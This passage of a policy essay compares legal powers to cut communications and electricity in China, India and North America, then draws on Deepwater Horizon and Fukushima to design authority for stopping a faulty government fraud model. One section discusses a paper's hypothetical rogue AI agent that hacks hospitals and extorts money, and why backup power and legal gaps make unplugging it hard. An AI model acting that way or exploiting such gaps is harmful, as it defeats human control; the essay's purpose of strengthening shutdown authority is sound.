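China's Cybersecurity Law has a much shorter provision. Article 60 of the amended law, in CSET's translation, permits temporary measures "such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions if the State Council, the central government headed by the premier, decides on or approves them. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) confirms. Older accounts cite the provision as Article 58.

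Article 60 requires the measures to be necessary to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major sudden incident that threatens public safety. It sets no maximum duration, does not require the government to publish its decision, provides for no review and does not specify who carries out the restriction.

State Council approval is a stricter requirement than a home secretary's signature. Rosson and Anthonio counted only two shutdowns in China in 2025, but that is poor evidence of restraint, because a government that can filter messages every day has less need to cut off a region. Under Article 52, the authorities can tell network operators to stop transmitting prohibited information and delete it, and can have foreign material blocked. The government has also cut off a region without relying on the State Council provision. Xinjiang lost access to most of the internet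 for about ten months in 2009 and 2010, years before the law existed.

Article 60 would be poorly suited to stopping one AI system because it covers communications across a region. Article 57 would fit better, because under it a network operator can be required, after a cybersecurity incident, to take technical measures to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. Those measures could presumably include switching off a model.

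### What India's detailed rules did not restrain

Detailed rules have had some effect in India. Most states now put an end date on their orders, and SFLC.in could show that specific officials had broken specific rules. The 2024 rules may also have contributed to the fall to 65 shutdowns, but a single year's figure cannot establish that. Governments that were still citing the old rules are also unlikely to have been following the new ones.

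The rules did much less to limit the reasons for a shutdown. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *26 Internet Shutdown Orders in Udaipur since Anuradha Bhasin!* reports that Rajasthan has suspended the internet to prevent cheating in exams. Officials only have to find a suspension "expedient" for public order, and they will seldom decide that it isn't. The government also bears little of the cost, because the suspension rules provide no compensation for shops and workers who lose a day's income. No independent body has to approve an order before it takes effect or soon afterwards.

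American law has fewer procedural safeguards than Indian law, but a president who wants to shut down wire communications must publicly proclaim a threat of war, and must pay the owners if he takes over their equipment. These requirements probably restrain him more than having to give written reasons would. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the two countries differ in much besides their telecom laws, and the secrecy around Procedure 303 hides part of the American record.

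India's nodal officers make shutdowns fast, which also makes unnecessary shutdowns easy. If a government required AI suppliers to appoint similar officers, a named person could stop a faulty model within minutes, but that person would also receive every order an official found expedient. This risk is small for an agency's own fraud model, because the agency suffers if it stops the model without good reason, but much larger for a commercial model that journalists and opposition parties use. For a model like that, the law should require a judge or another independent body to review the order within a day or two, and should count repeated orders as one.

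## Power grids: who may cut supply, and whether that could stop an AI system

North American grid operators may disconnect customers on their own judgment, without the government order that an Indian phone company needs before suspending a service, and they must do so when the grid is in danger. In August 2003, operators in Ohio had this authority but didn't use it, and about 50 million people lost power. The authority exists to keep the grid stable, however, and American officials have no comparable power to cut off a customer because of what its computers are doing.

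### Cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied

Supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment. If power lines or generators fail and operators can't find enough electricity elsewhere, they "shed load", disconnecting some customers so that the others keep power.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability rules for the power grid, which bind American companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations*, each transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage lines in an area, "shall act" to keep its area reliable, directly or by instructing others. A reliability coordinator oversees a wider region. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2015), which FERC approved later that year, requires the coordinator to act or direct others to act, and classes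 failure to do so as a severe violation.

These duties fall on companies, so each company must authorise the person on shift. In Alberta, a Canadian province with its own version of the rules, AESO's *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority* requires the grid operator to give its control-room staff the authority to "independently direct real time actions". A shift operator there can cut off part of a city without calling a manager or a minister. Under AESO's *Transmission Operations*, which takes effect in 2028, local network operators must obey such an instruction unless, for example, it is physically impossible or unsafe.

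Utilities prepare for these instructions. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in the middle of North America, describes plans that account for critical customers and equipment that sheds load automatically. Many utilities have software that shows the operator how much power each circuit is carrying and requires confirmation before switching it off. The night engineer at the benefits agency would be in a similar position if she had written permission to stop the fraud model and a tested list of what else would stop with it.

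Operators used this authority in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power stations in Texas and neighbouring states. According to FERC (2024), it was the largest controlled load shedding in American history, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, later said that the state had been less than five minutes from an uncontrolled collapse that could have taken weeks to repair. But utilities also cut off gas wells and pipelines that power stations depended on, because nobody had listed them as critical, and this made the shortage worse.

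### Ohio, 14 August 2003

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid in northern Ohio was secure at 3:05 that afternoon. Over the next 37 minutes, three of the local utility FirstEnergy's main lines touched trees and shut down. Each loss pushed more electricity onto the remaining lines. At 4:05:57 an overloaded line called Sammis–Star also shut down, and after that no one could have stopped the cascade. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

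The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout. That was just over a fifth of the area's demand and about a fortieth of the load eventually lost. The Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, thought the trouble would then have remained "a local Ohio problem".

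The industry's policies at the time gave system operators the responsibility and authority to relieve such an overload, and allowed them 30 minutes to return the grid to safe limits. Although FirstEnergy's operators had this authority, they did not use it, for several reasons.

FirstEnergy's control room staff did not initially know there was a problem. Their alarm software failed at about 2:14, and the first evidence that anyone in the room recognised the problem dates from 3:42. They had no wall map board, which might have shown them which lines were out. Neighbouring grid companies rang about failed lines, and an operator at the Perry nuclear plant rang three times to warn that his generator was close to shutting down, but FirstEnergy's staff thought the fault was probably on somebody else's system. They also rarely passed these warnings on to one another. One operator sat across the hall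 from the rest, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

At about 3:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. That left 20 minutes to act, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency or tried to shed load. The operators may not have been able to shed enough in that time. They could disconnect customers quickly only in the few places where they could operate the switches remotely. Elsewhere the plan relied on calling out staff to switch circuits by hand. The company had written the plan for a shortage of power, not for overloaded lines, and had never trained the operators on a simulator. It also had no automatic load shedding in the area.

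FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO, the regional coordinator, authority over it. The task force concluded that MISO should have issued directives anyway, because industry policy required it to. That seems a lot to ask, since MISO could monitor FirstEnergy's lines only partly and had doubtful power over the company. Still, a telephone call telling FirstEnergy to shed load might have worked.

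Timing made the decision harder. As lines failed, the load that operators needed to shed grew rapidly, so an operator who acted at half past three would have cut off fewer people than one who acted later, but on weaker evidence. If she had prevented the blackout, she could not have pointed to it to justify the cut when tens of thousands of people in Cleveland asked why they had lost power.

The task force recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, and state publicly that shedding load is not a sign of failure. Protection still varies: the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which blocked lawsuits against it over the 2021 storm, but an individual operator elsewhere may depend on her employer and her state's law. The EU's AI Act doesn't even recommend such protection for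 the human overseers it requires.

Many of these failings had occurred before. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists poor training and operators' inability to see what was happening among the factors common to earlier blackouts, including those of 1965 and 1996. Operators' permission to cut supply was not enough to prevent the 2003 blackout. Compliance with NERC's rules was voluntary at the time. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, which gave companies a reason to train operators and buy better tools.

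### Emergency orders from Washington

The federal government can also issue its own orders under two sections of the Federal Power Act. Section 202(c) dates from 1935, and Congress added section 215A in 2015.

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | The Secretary of Energy | The president, in a written directive to the Secretary |
| Who gives the orders | The Secretary | The Secretary |
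| Trigger | A war, or an emergency caused by a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes" | A cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, or an imminent danger of one |
| What the orders may require | Temporary connections, and the generation, delivery, exchange or transmission of electricity | Emergency measures necessary to protect or restore the reliability of that infrastructure |
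| How long they last | No general limit, but at most 90 days at a time if an order may conflict with environmental law | 15 days, renewable if the president finds that the emergency or the need for the measures continues |

The Secretary can use either power without notice or a hearing. Section 215A also protects companies from liability for obeying an order. The task force wanted similar protection for load shedding.

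Recent energy secretaries have used section 202(c) mainly to keep electricity flowing, including through what Canary Media calls "stay-open orders" to ageing coal and gas plants. In 2025, the attorneys general of nine states objected to the department's forecast of future shortages, which they expected it to use to justify more of these orders. They argued that the department had unreasonably assumed that markets, grid operators and state regulators would do nothing for five years.

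Anyone opposing an order must first ask the department to reconsider it, and can then go to a federal appeals court. The order usually stays in force during this process. For example, the Sierra Club and other groups asked the department to reconsider and suspend an order to the Centralia power plant in Washington State, and attached PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) as evidence.

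In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October it authorised a power distributor to switch large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both orders presumably relied on section 202(c). They show that the government can get a data centre off the grid quickly, but their aim was to free electricity for other people while the computers kept running.

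### Would a malfunctioning AI system count?

The benefits agency's fraud model meets neither trigger. It harms claimants, but the lights stay on.

A more dangerous system might meet the emergency requirement. Suppose an AI agent running in an Ohio data centre is disrupting hospitals in several states. A government lawyer could argue that the statute's phrase "other causes" covers any emergency, but the surrounding words all concern a lack of electricity, and the department's own regulations define an emergency as an unexpectedly inadequate supply of it. The remedy would be harder to justify. Congress authorised orders to connect and deliver, so the Secretary would have to argue that delivering power to everyone except one data centre is a form of delivery. The data centre could also argue that the states regulate most sales of electricity to final customers.

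Section 215A would fit better if the agent were attacking the grid itself. The Secretary can issue orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, and a large data centre connected to high-voltage lines is arguably a user. The Secretary could then perhaps order the data centre to shut down its computers as well as disconnect from the grid.

However, the statute requires a "malicious act". Malice would be easy to establish if a criminal had used the agent to attack a utility. If the agent was doing something its owner never intended, the owner's lawyers would argue that software has no malice and that nobody else involved had any either. Courts might not accept this while substations were failing, but a careful official would want the question settled beforehand. A malicious attack on hospitals would not qualify unless it also endangered the electricity supply.

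A grid operator can disconnect a data centre at once if a faulty AI system makes the building's demand swing violently enough to threaten nearby lines. The operator doesn't need to know that AI is involved.

### Texas and its largest new customers

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies mainly to customers that need at least 75 megawatts, such as large data centres. For those connecting after the end of 2025, the utility must have a procedure and any necessary equipment to cut their demand when ERCOT, the grid operator, orders load shedding. Critical industrial and gas customers are exempt. When load shedding is close, ERCOT can also require large customers with substantial backup generation to start it or reduce their use.

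This is a sensible way to make an order workable. The utility installs the equipment and agrees on the procedure before it connects the customer, so nobody has to work out during an emergency which switch feeds which building. A similar arrangement could have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

The legislature designed it for shortages, though. If the grid had plenty of spare power, a rogue AI system in a Dallas data centre would give ERCOT no reason to use it. During a shortage, a data centre can satisfy the state by switching to its own generators, because that takes its demand off the grid. Many AI systems would also fall below the 75-megawatt threshold. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

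Texas could let officials use the same equipment for an AI emergency, but the legislature would have to say who decides and on what evidence. ERCOT's engineers are experts in electricity and have no particular ability to judge whether a model is out of control.

### Why officials can't count on pulling the plug

In the most detailed study of the question, an October 2026 paper from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI system quickly enough. They study "loss of control", in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own. They leave out ordinary system failures because those systems have owners whom officials can order to act. The fraud model has such an owner, so the agency that runs it would hardly need the electricity company to shut it down.

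They also set aside a catastrophe so severe that officials would ignore the law, and use a more modest example. A mid-sized company runs an AI agent on rented equipment in a shared data centre. The agent has broken into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begun extracting money from them. The developer of the underlying model has no control over this version. This is the right case to study because a utility's lawyers would still expect to be held accountable for their actions.

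Operators can disconnect a factory in seconds to save the grid, but the rules don't provide for urgent disconnection for reasons unrelated to the grid. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) slightly overstates this gap when it summarises the paper's legal finding as a lack of rules for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility. It is more exact in saying that electricity law took shape before anyone imagined a computing facility harming people thousands of miles away.

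A utility would therefore be in a difficult position if a federal official phoned to ask it to cut power. It generally has a duty to serve customers who pay. State rules usually require notice before a disconnection, except for immediate hazards such as dangerous wiring, and a rogue program doesn't clearly qualify. The utility also can't disconnect one tenant's machines from outside, so in a shared data centre it would have to cut off the other tenants too, which might include a hospital's records service or another government agency. If the official turned out to be wrong or an impostor, the utility could face claims from every business in the building.

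If private companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if delay would cause irreparable harm. In April 2011, a judge in Connecticut let the government take over the servers behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and instruct the infected machines to stop running the criminals' software. But the Justice Department had already prepared that case. In a sudden emergency, government lawyers would first have to establish where the system was running, who controlled the equipment and which law allowed the judge to intervene. Colgan and colleagues regard finding the hardware as a serious obstacle in itself.

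Backup power is the main practical limit on stopping an AI system by cutting its grid supply. Large data centres have batteries that take over immediately and generators, usually diesel, that start soon afterwards. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop" and cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection was severed. An official who obtained a disconnection would still need someone inside the building to turn off the generators, and it would be easier to ask that person to turn off the computers.

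The paper's criticism that current proposals neglect how to carry out a shutdown is convincing on electricity. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, contains no instructions for utilities or data centre owners. The criticism is less fair to the bill's rules for AI companies, which do address how to carry out a shutdown.

An agency that rents space in a commercial data centre can solve much of this problem by contract, without any change to electricity law. The data centre's staff can usually cut all power to a single rack, including backup power from batteries and generators, without affecting other tenants. The contract would need to specify which racks are the agency's, who on each shift may switch them off, and how those people can verify that a caller is from the agency.

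## Drilling rigs and reactors: when the person at the controls must decide

An engineer who can cut the power to a rack of computers still has to decide whether to do it, perhaps while her superiors disagree or don't answer the phone. Rig crews and nuclear plant staff have faced similar decisions with far more at stake. On the Deepwater Horizon in 2010, the captain asked for permission to disconnect the rig from an erupting well, although he didn't need it. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the plant manager secretly ignored an instruction to stop pumping seawater into an overheated reactor.

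### Two people in charge of one rig

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig that Transocean owned and operated, was drilling the Macondo well for BP about 40 miles off Louisiana. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) explains that two people shared command. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The master, or captain, was in charge when it moved between locations and in an emergency. In an emergency at a well, the manager therefore had to hand command to the master when everyone was busiest. The Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, had permitted this split only because of a "clerical error" in classifying it.

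The rig had an emergency disconnect system designed to seal the well and release the rig so it could move away. At about 9:50 p.m. on 20 April, drilling mud and gas shot up from the well. Two explosions followed, and the second knocked out the electricity.

A subsea supervisor, responsible for the equipment on the seabed, came to the bridge and told the master he was disconnecting. The master told him to calm down and said they were not going to. BP's representative, standing by the control panel, said the drilling crew had already closed the well. The supervisor saw alarms flashing and said he was getting off, and the representative replied, "Yeah, hit the button." The supervisor pressed it. The panel lit up as if the system were working, but there was no hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel.

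About five minutes later the installation manager reached the bridge. The master asked him for permission to disconnect, received it and gave the order. The supervisor answered that he had already pressed the button.

The master had refused to use his power to activate the system, then asked permission from a man whose command should already have ended. He told investigators he had not known he could activate it himself. Only one person tried to disconnect early enough to make a difference, going against what the master had said, with encouragement from a customer's representative. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

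It's unclear how much the confusion over command contributed. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded only that it "may have impacted" the decision to disconnect. The shipping news site gCaptain complained in its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* (2011) that many of the findings rested on speculation, and that criticism is fair here. The system had no hydraulic power by the time the supervisor pressed the button, so even if the master had known his powers and acted a few minutes sooner, the attempt might still have failed.

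The finding about the engines is stronger. Gas alarms sounded on the bridge before the second explosion, which probably started in or beside an engine room. Shutting down the engines at once might have prevented or delayed that explosion, but Transocean had given the bridge crew no training or procedure on when to do so. The crew held fire drills at the same time every week, the drilling staff did not have to attend, and nobody had practised for a blowout that would force them to abandon the rig. In its January 2011 report, the presidential commission on the spill also wanted crews to rehearse the decision to disconnect the rig from the well.

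### Anyone may stop work, and one person decides when it restarts

In 2013 American regulators added two kinds of authority to the rules for offshore oil and gas operators. The current text is in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*.

| | Stop-work authority (30 CFR 250.1930) | Ultimate work authority (30 CFR 250.1931) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Everyone who works there, including contractors | One person at a time |
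| When it applies | When there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | At all times |
| What the holder may do | Stop the work or refuse a task, and others must comply immediately | Make final decisions, including when stopped work may resume; in an emergency, take whatever action the holder judges most effective |
| How people know who holds it | New workers learn about it in training, and every written safety analysis of a job mentions it | The operator identifies the holder in advance and makes sure everyone knows, including when the authority passes to someone else |

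When a rig and a platform are working together, one person must hold ultimate authority over both. The operator must also consider Coast Guard rules on who is in charge. A rig could still have both a master and an installation manager, but everybody aboard should know which of them has the final say at any given moment.

The right to stop work probably doesn't include the right to disconnect a rig. A worker in the subsea supervisor's position could halt the drilling, but the rules leave the drastic step of disconnecting to the person with ultimate authority. This leaves a gap in authority if that person is injured or can't reach the bridge. The operator can fill the gap in its emergency plan, which must assign authority to start an emergency response. Crews must practise the plan in realistic drills.

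Workers may stop a job "without fear of reprisal" if the danger could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm. A worker who had good grounds but turned out to be wrong should therefore still be safe from punishment. The regulator enforces this and can cite, fine or disqualify the operator. This part of the rules doesn't let a worker the company has punished claim compensation.

### Fukushima: nobody's job for nine hours

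When an earthquake struck Japan on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, and the tsunami that followed destroyed the power supply for most of the plant's cooling. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later calculated that damage to the core of reactor 1 began at about 6:50 that evening.

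At 5:12 p.m. the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, told his staff to consider pumping water into the reactor with fire engines. Nobody started work on this in earnest until about two the next morning. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the government inquiry's interim report, explains that no team thought the job was theirs. The operations team handled the indoor pipes, the plant's fire brigade put out fires, and the recovery team made repairs. Yoshida had the authority to give the order, but TEPCO's accident plans did not assign anyone to carry it out.

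The fire engines began pumping fresh water at about 4 a.m., but supplies were limited. The sea was next to the plant, though TEPCO knew that salt water might leave the reactor unusable. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* gives the order of events on 12 March:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Yoshida orders preparations for using seawater, and TEPCO's president approves |
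| 2:54 p.m. | Yoshida orders the switch to seawater |
| 3:36 p.m. | The reactor 1 building explodes, damaging the hoses |
| 6:05 p.m. | TEPCO's staff hear that the industry minister has made a legal order to inject seawater |
| 7:04 p.m. | Pumping begins, and TEPCO tells the nuclear regulator two minutes later |
| 7:25 p.m. | TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office reports that the office has not yet approved |

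### The instruction to stop, and why Yoshida carried on

The liaison was Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO executive. At a briefing that began at about six, Prime Minister Naoto Kan had asked for assurances that seawater would not restart the nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's account contains no order from Kan to stop the pumping. Takekuro thought that continuing without first convincing Kan would damage TEPCO's relations with the government, and that a pause would be short. TEPCO's headquarters felt it could hardly proceed while Kan, who led the national nuclear emergency headquarters, was still considering the question. TEPCO's headquarters and the plant agreed to suspend the injection.

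The instruction had very little authority. Under TEPCO's own arrangements, Yoshida was responsible for carrying out emergency measures at the plant, while headquarters supplied staff and equipment and confirmed important decisions. The company's president had already approved injecting seawater, and the industry minister had ordered it. Headquarters gave the instruction because it thought it needed a further approval that it had not yet received.

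Yoshida kept pumping because he believed nothing mattered more for keeping the accident from getting worse. He later told investigators that he had quietly instructed the man in charge of the pumps to ignore what he was about to say, then announced the suspension loudly enough for headquarters to hear on the video link. When the story came out, TEPCO reprimanded him verbally for disobeying and not reporting it earlier.

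*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) concluded that the prime minister's office should not have intervened in matters TEPCO could handle, including the injection of seawater. It also harshly criticized TEPCO's headquarters, which "ended up simply relaying" the office's wishes when it should have supported the plant. The commission wanted the operator to be responsible for halting and cooling reactors, and governments for protecting people outside the plant.

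Kan had some excuse, because his officials couldn't answer his technical questions and the normal channels for information had broken down. A restarted chain reaction would also have endangered people well beyond the plant. His question was a good one, but TEPCO's managers wrongly treated it as an order.

Yoshida sometimes deferred to the prime minister's office. According to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, part of the government inquiry's final report, the office's advice usually matched what he had already decided. On several occasions when it didn't, he and headquarters gave the advice priority, for instance over putting fresh water into reactor 3.

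His disobedience may also have made less difference than its fame suggests. The core had already been suffering damage for a full day, and TEPCO later found that some of the water had leaked into other pipes on its way to the reactor. The deception also had a drawback, because for nearly an hour headquarters and the government believed that nobody was cooling the reactor. When a manager has to deceive his superiors to do his job, they end up making decisions based on false information.

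### The American rule for departing from a reactor's licence

An American reactor's licence includes detailed conditions on how to run the plant. Since 1983, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), has let plants depart from those conditions in an emergency if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no obvious alternative within the licence would protect people equally well. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a newer set of NRC reactor rules, uses the same test.

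Under 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. She doesn't have to ask the NRC first, but the plant must report the departure within an hour. A separate rule in the eCFR allows departures in a national security emergency, but only if Congress or the president has established that emergency. In an ordinary accident, the senior operator can use the power on her own judgment.

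This American rule might not have spared Yoshida his dilemma. *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a proposed NRC guidance notice, explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may decide. She can act without waiting for absent superiors, but if more senior managers are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither a licence nor her agreement. TEPCO's headquarters was available to Yoshida by video link.

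The rule would still have helped in another way, because it sets a test for the action and a minimum rank for the person approving it but does not require a head of government's approval. An executive in Takekuro's position would therefore have had to overrule the plant on the company's own responsibility.

### What a government AI office could copy

The benefits agency with the faulty fraud model could start by naming the post that has the power to stop the model. To handle staff turnover, which worried the budget office, the offshore rules let an operator assign ultimate authority to "an individual or position" and require the operator to tell everyone when that authority changes hands. An agency could give the same notice at every shift change.

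The night engineer also needs written permission to act, granted before any emergency. The reactor test would adapt well to her case, allowing her to act if claimants face serious harm before a manager can respond and no ordinary procedure would protect them equally well. The permission should also cover actions other than shutdown. At Fukushima the safe choice was to keep the pumps running, and at the benefits agency it may be to restore an earlier version of the model.

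Suppose an aide rings the operator to say that the minister's office hasn't approved the change. Her instructions should name the people who can overrule her and require them to do so in their own names. An aide who is only passing on unease could then report her decision but not reverse it. Someone other than the manager who accepted the model's risk should decide when to restart it.

Protection from punishment is harder to copy, because existing law was not written for this engineer's situation. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Two maintenance men had refused to walk on a wire screen after a colleague had recently fallen through it and died. But the fraud model endangers claimants, not the engineer. Federal whistleblower law protects civil servants who report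 certain dangers or refuse an order that would make them break the law, and switching off a model is neither a report nor a refusal.

The person at the controls is unlikely to pay damages, since federal law generally makes the government the defendant when employees cause harm in the course of their work. Her job and next promotion are at greater risk. The agency can promise in writing not to discipline anyone who stops a system on a reasonable belief and reports it at once, even if the belief proves wrong. Grid operators and the EU's human overseers could benefit from a similar promise. Where a supplier's technician has the controls, the contract should require her employer to make the same promise.

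### What does not carry over

The NRC requires each reactor operator and senior operator to hold a personal licence, so when it lets a senior operator depart from the rules, it relies on someone whose competence it has already checked. No regulator licenses the people who run government AI systems. An agency can train and test its own engineers, but a manager who doubts the night engineer's judgment has no outside qualification to rely on.

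Engineers also broadly agree that a reactor is safe when it is shut down and cool, and a rig when it is clear of a sealed well, though reaching that state can be hard. But stopping is not always harmless. The NRC recognises in its guidance on *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* that strict compliance can force a shutdown with no benefit to health or safety. An AI system may have no agreed safe state, since switching off the fraud model could stop every payment.

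The rig's crew could see the fire. Stopping work needlessly would mainly have cost money, since BP was paying about half a million dollars a day for the rig. The benefits engineer is in no danger whatever she does, and both the faulty model and a badly planned shutdown hurt people she will never meet. She might not learn until Monday that her shutdown had delayed thousands of rent payments. She needs a screen that shows how many payments the system is holding, as well as one that shows whether the model is running.

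### Needless and malicious stops

The Deepwater Horizon offers some evidence that workers who are allowed to stop unsafe work may be afraid to do it. Workers there had the company's permission. Yet in a survey a few weeks before the disaster, 46 per cent of the crew thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission. The survey can't show how many stops workers avoided, but it suggests that permission on paper was not enough. Managers may have the opposite concern, that if every engineer can stop a system, some will do it too readily and a disgruntled one may do it on purpose.

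The objection still has some merit, because people who put up with too many false alarms tend to disable the safeguard. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the crew had set some gas detectors not to sound an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake sleeping people. If engineers paused the fraud model every week for no good reason, their managers would probably take away the power to pause it, and the engineers would not have it when they needed it. For the same reason, the agency should also protect engineers who reasonably decide to leave the model running, or they will learn that stopping it is always the safer choice for them.

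The risk of malice is a weaker argument against written permission. An engineer with the password can already sabotage the system, though permission might give her an excuse. The agency can record every stop and limit what one person may do alone. A single engineer could be allowed to pause the model or restore an earlier version, because a duty manager can reverse either step within minutes. Shutting down the whole payment system should require two people, because claimants would feel the effects long after someone turned it back on.
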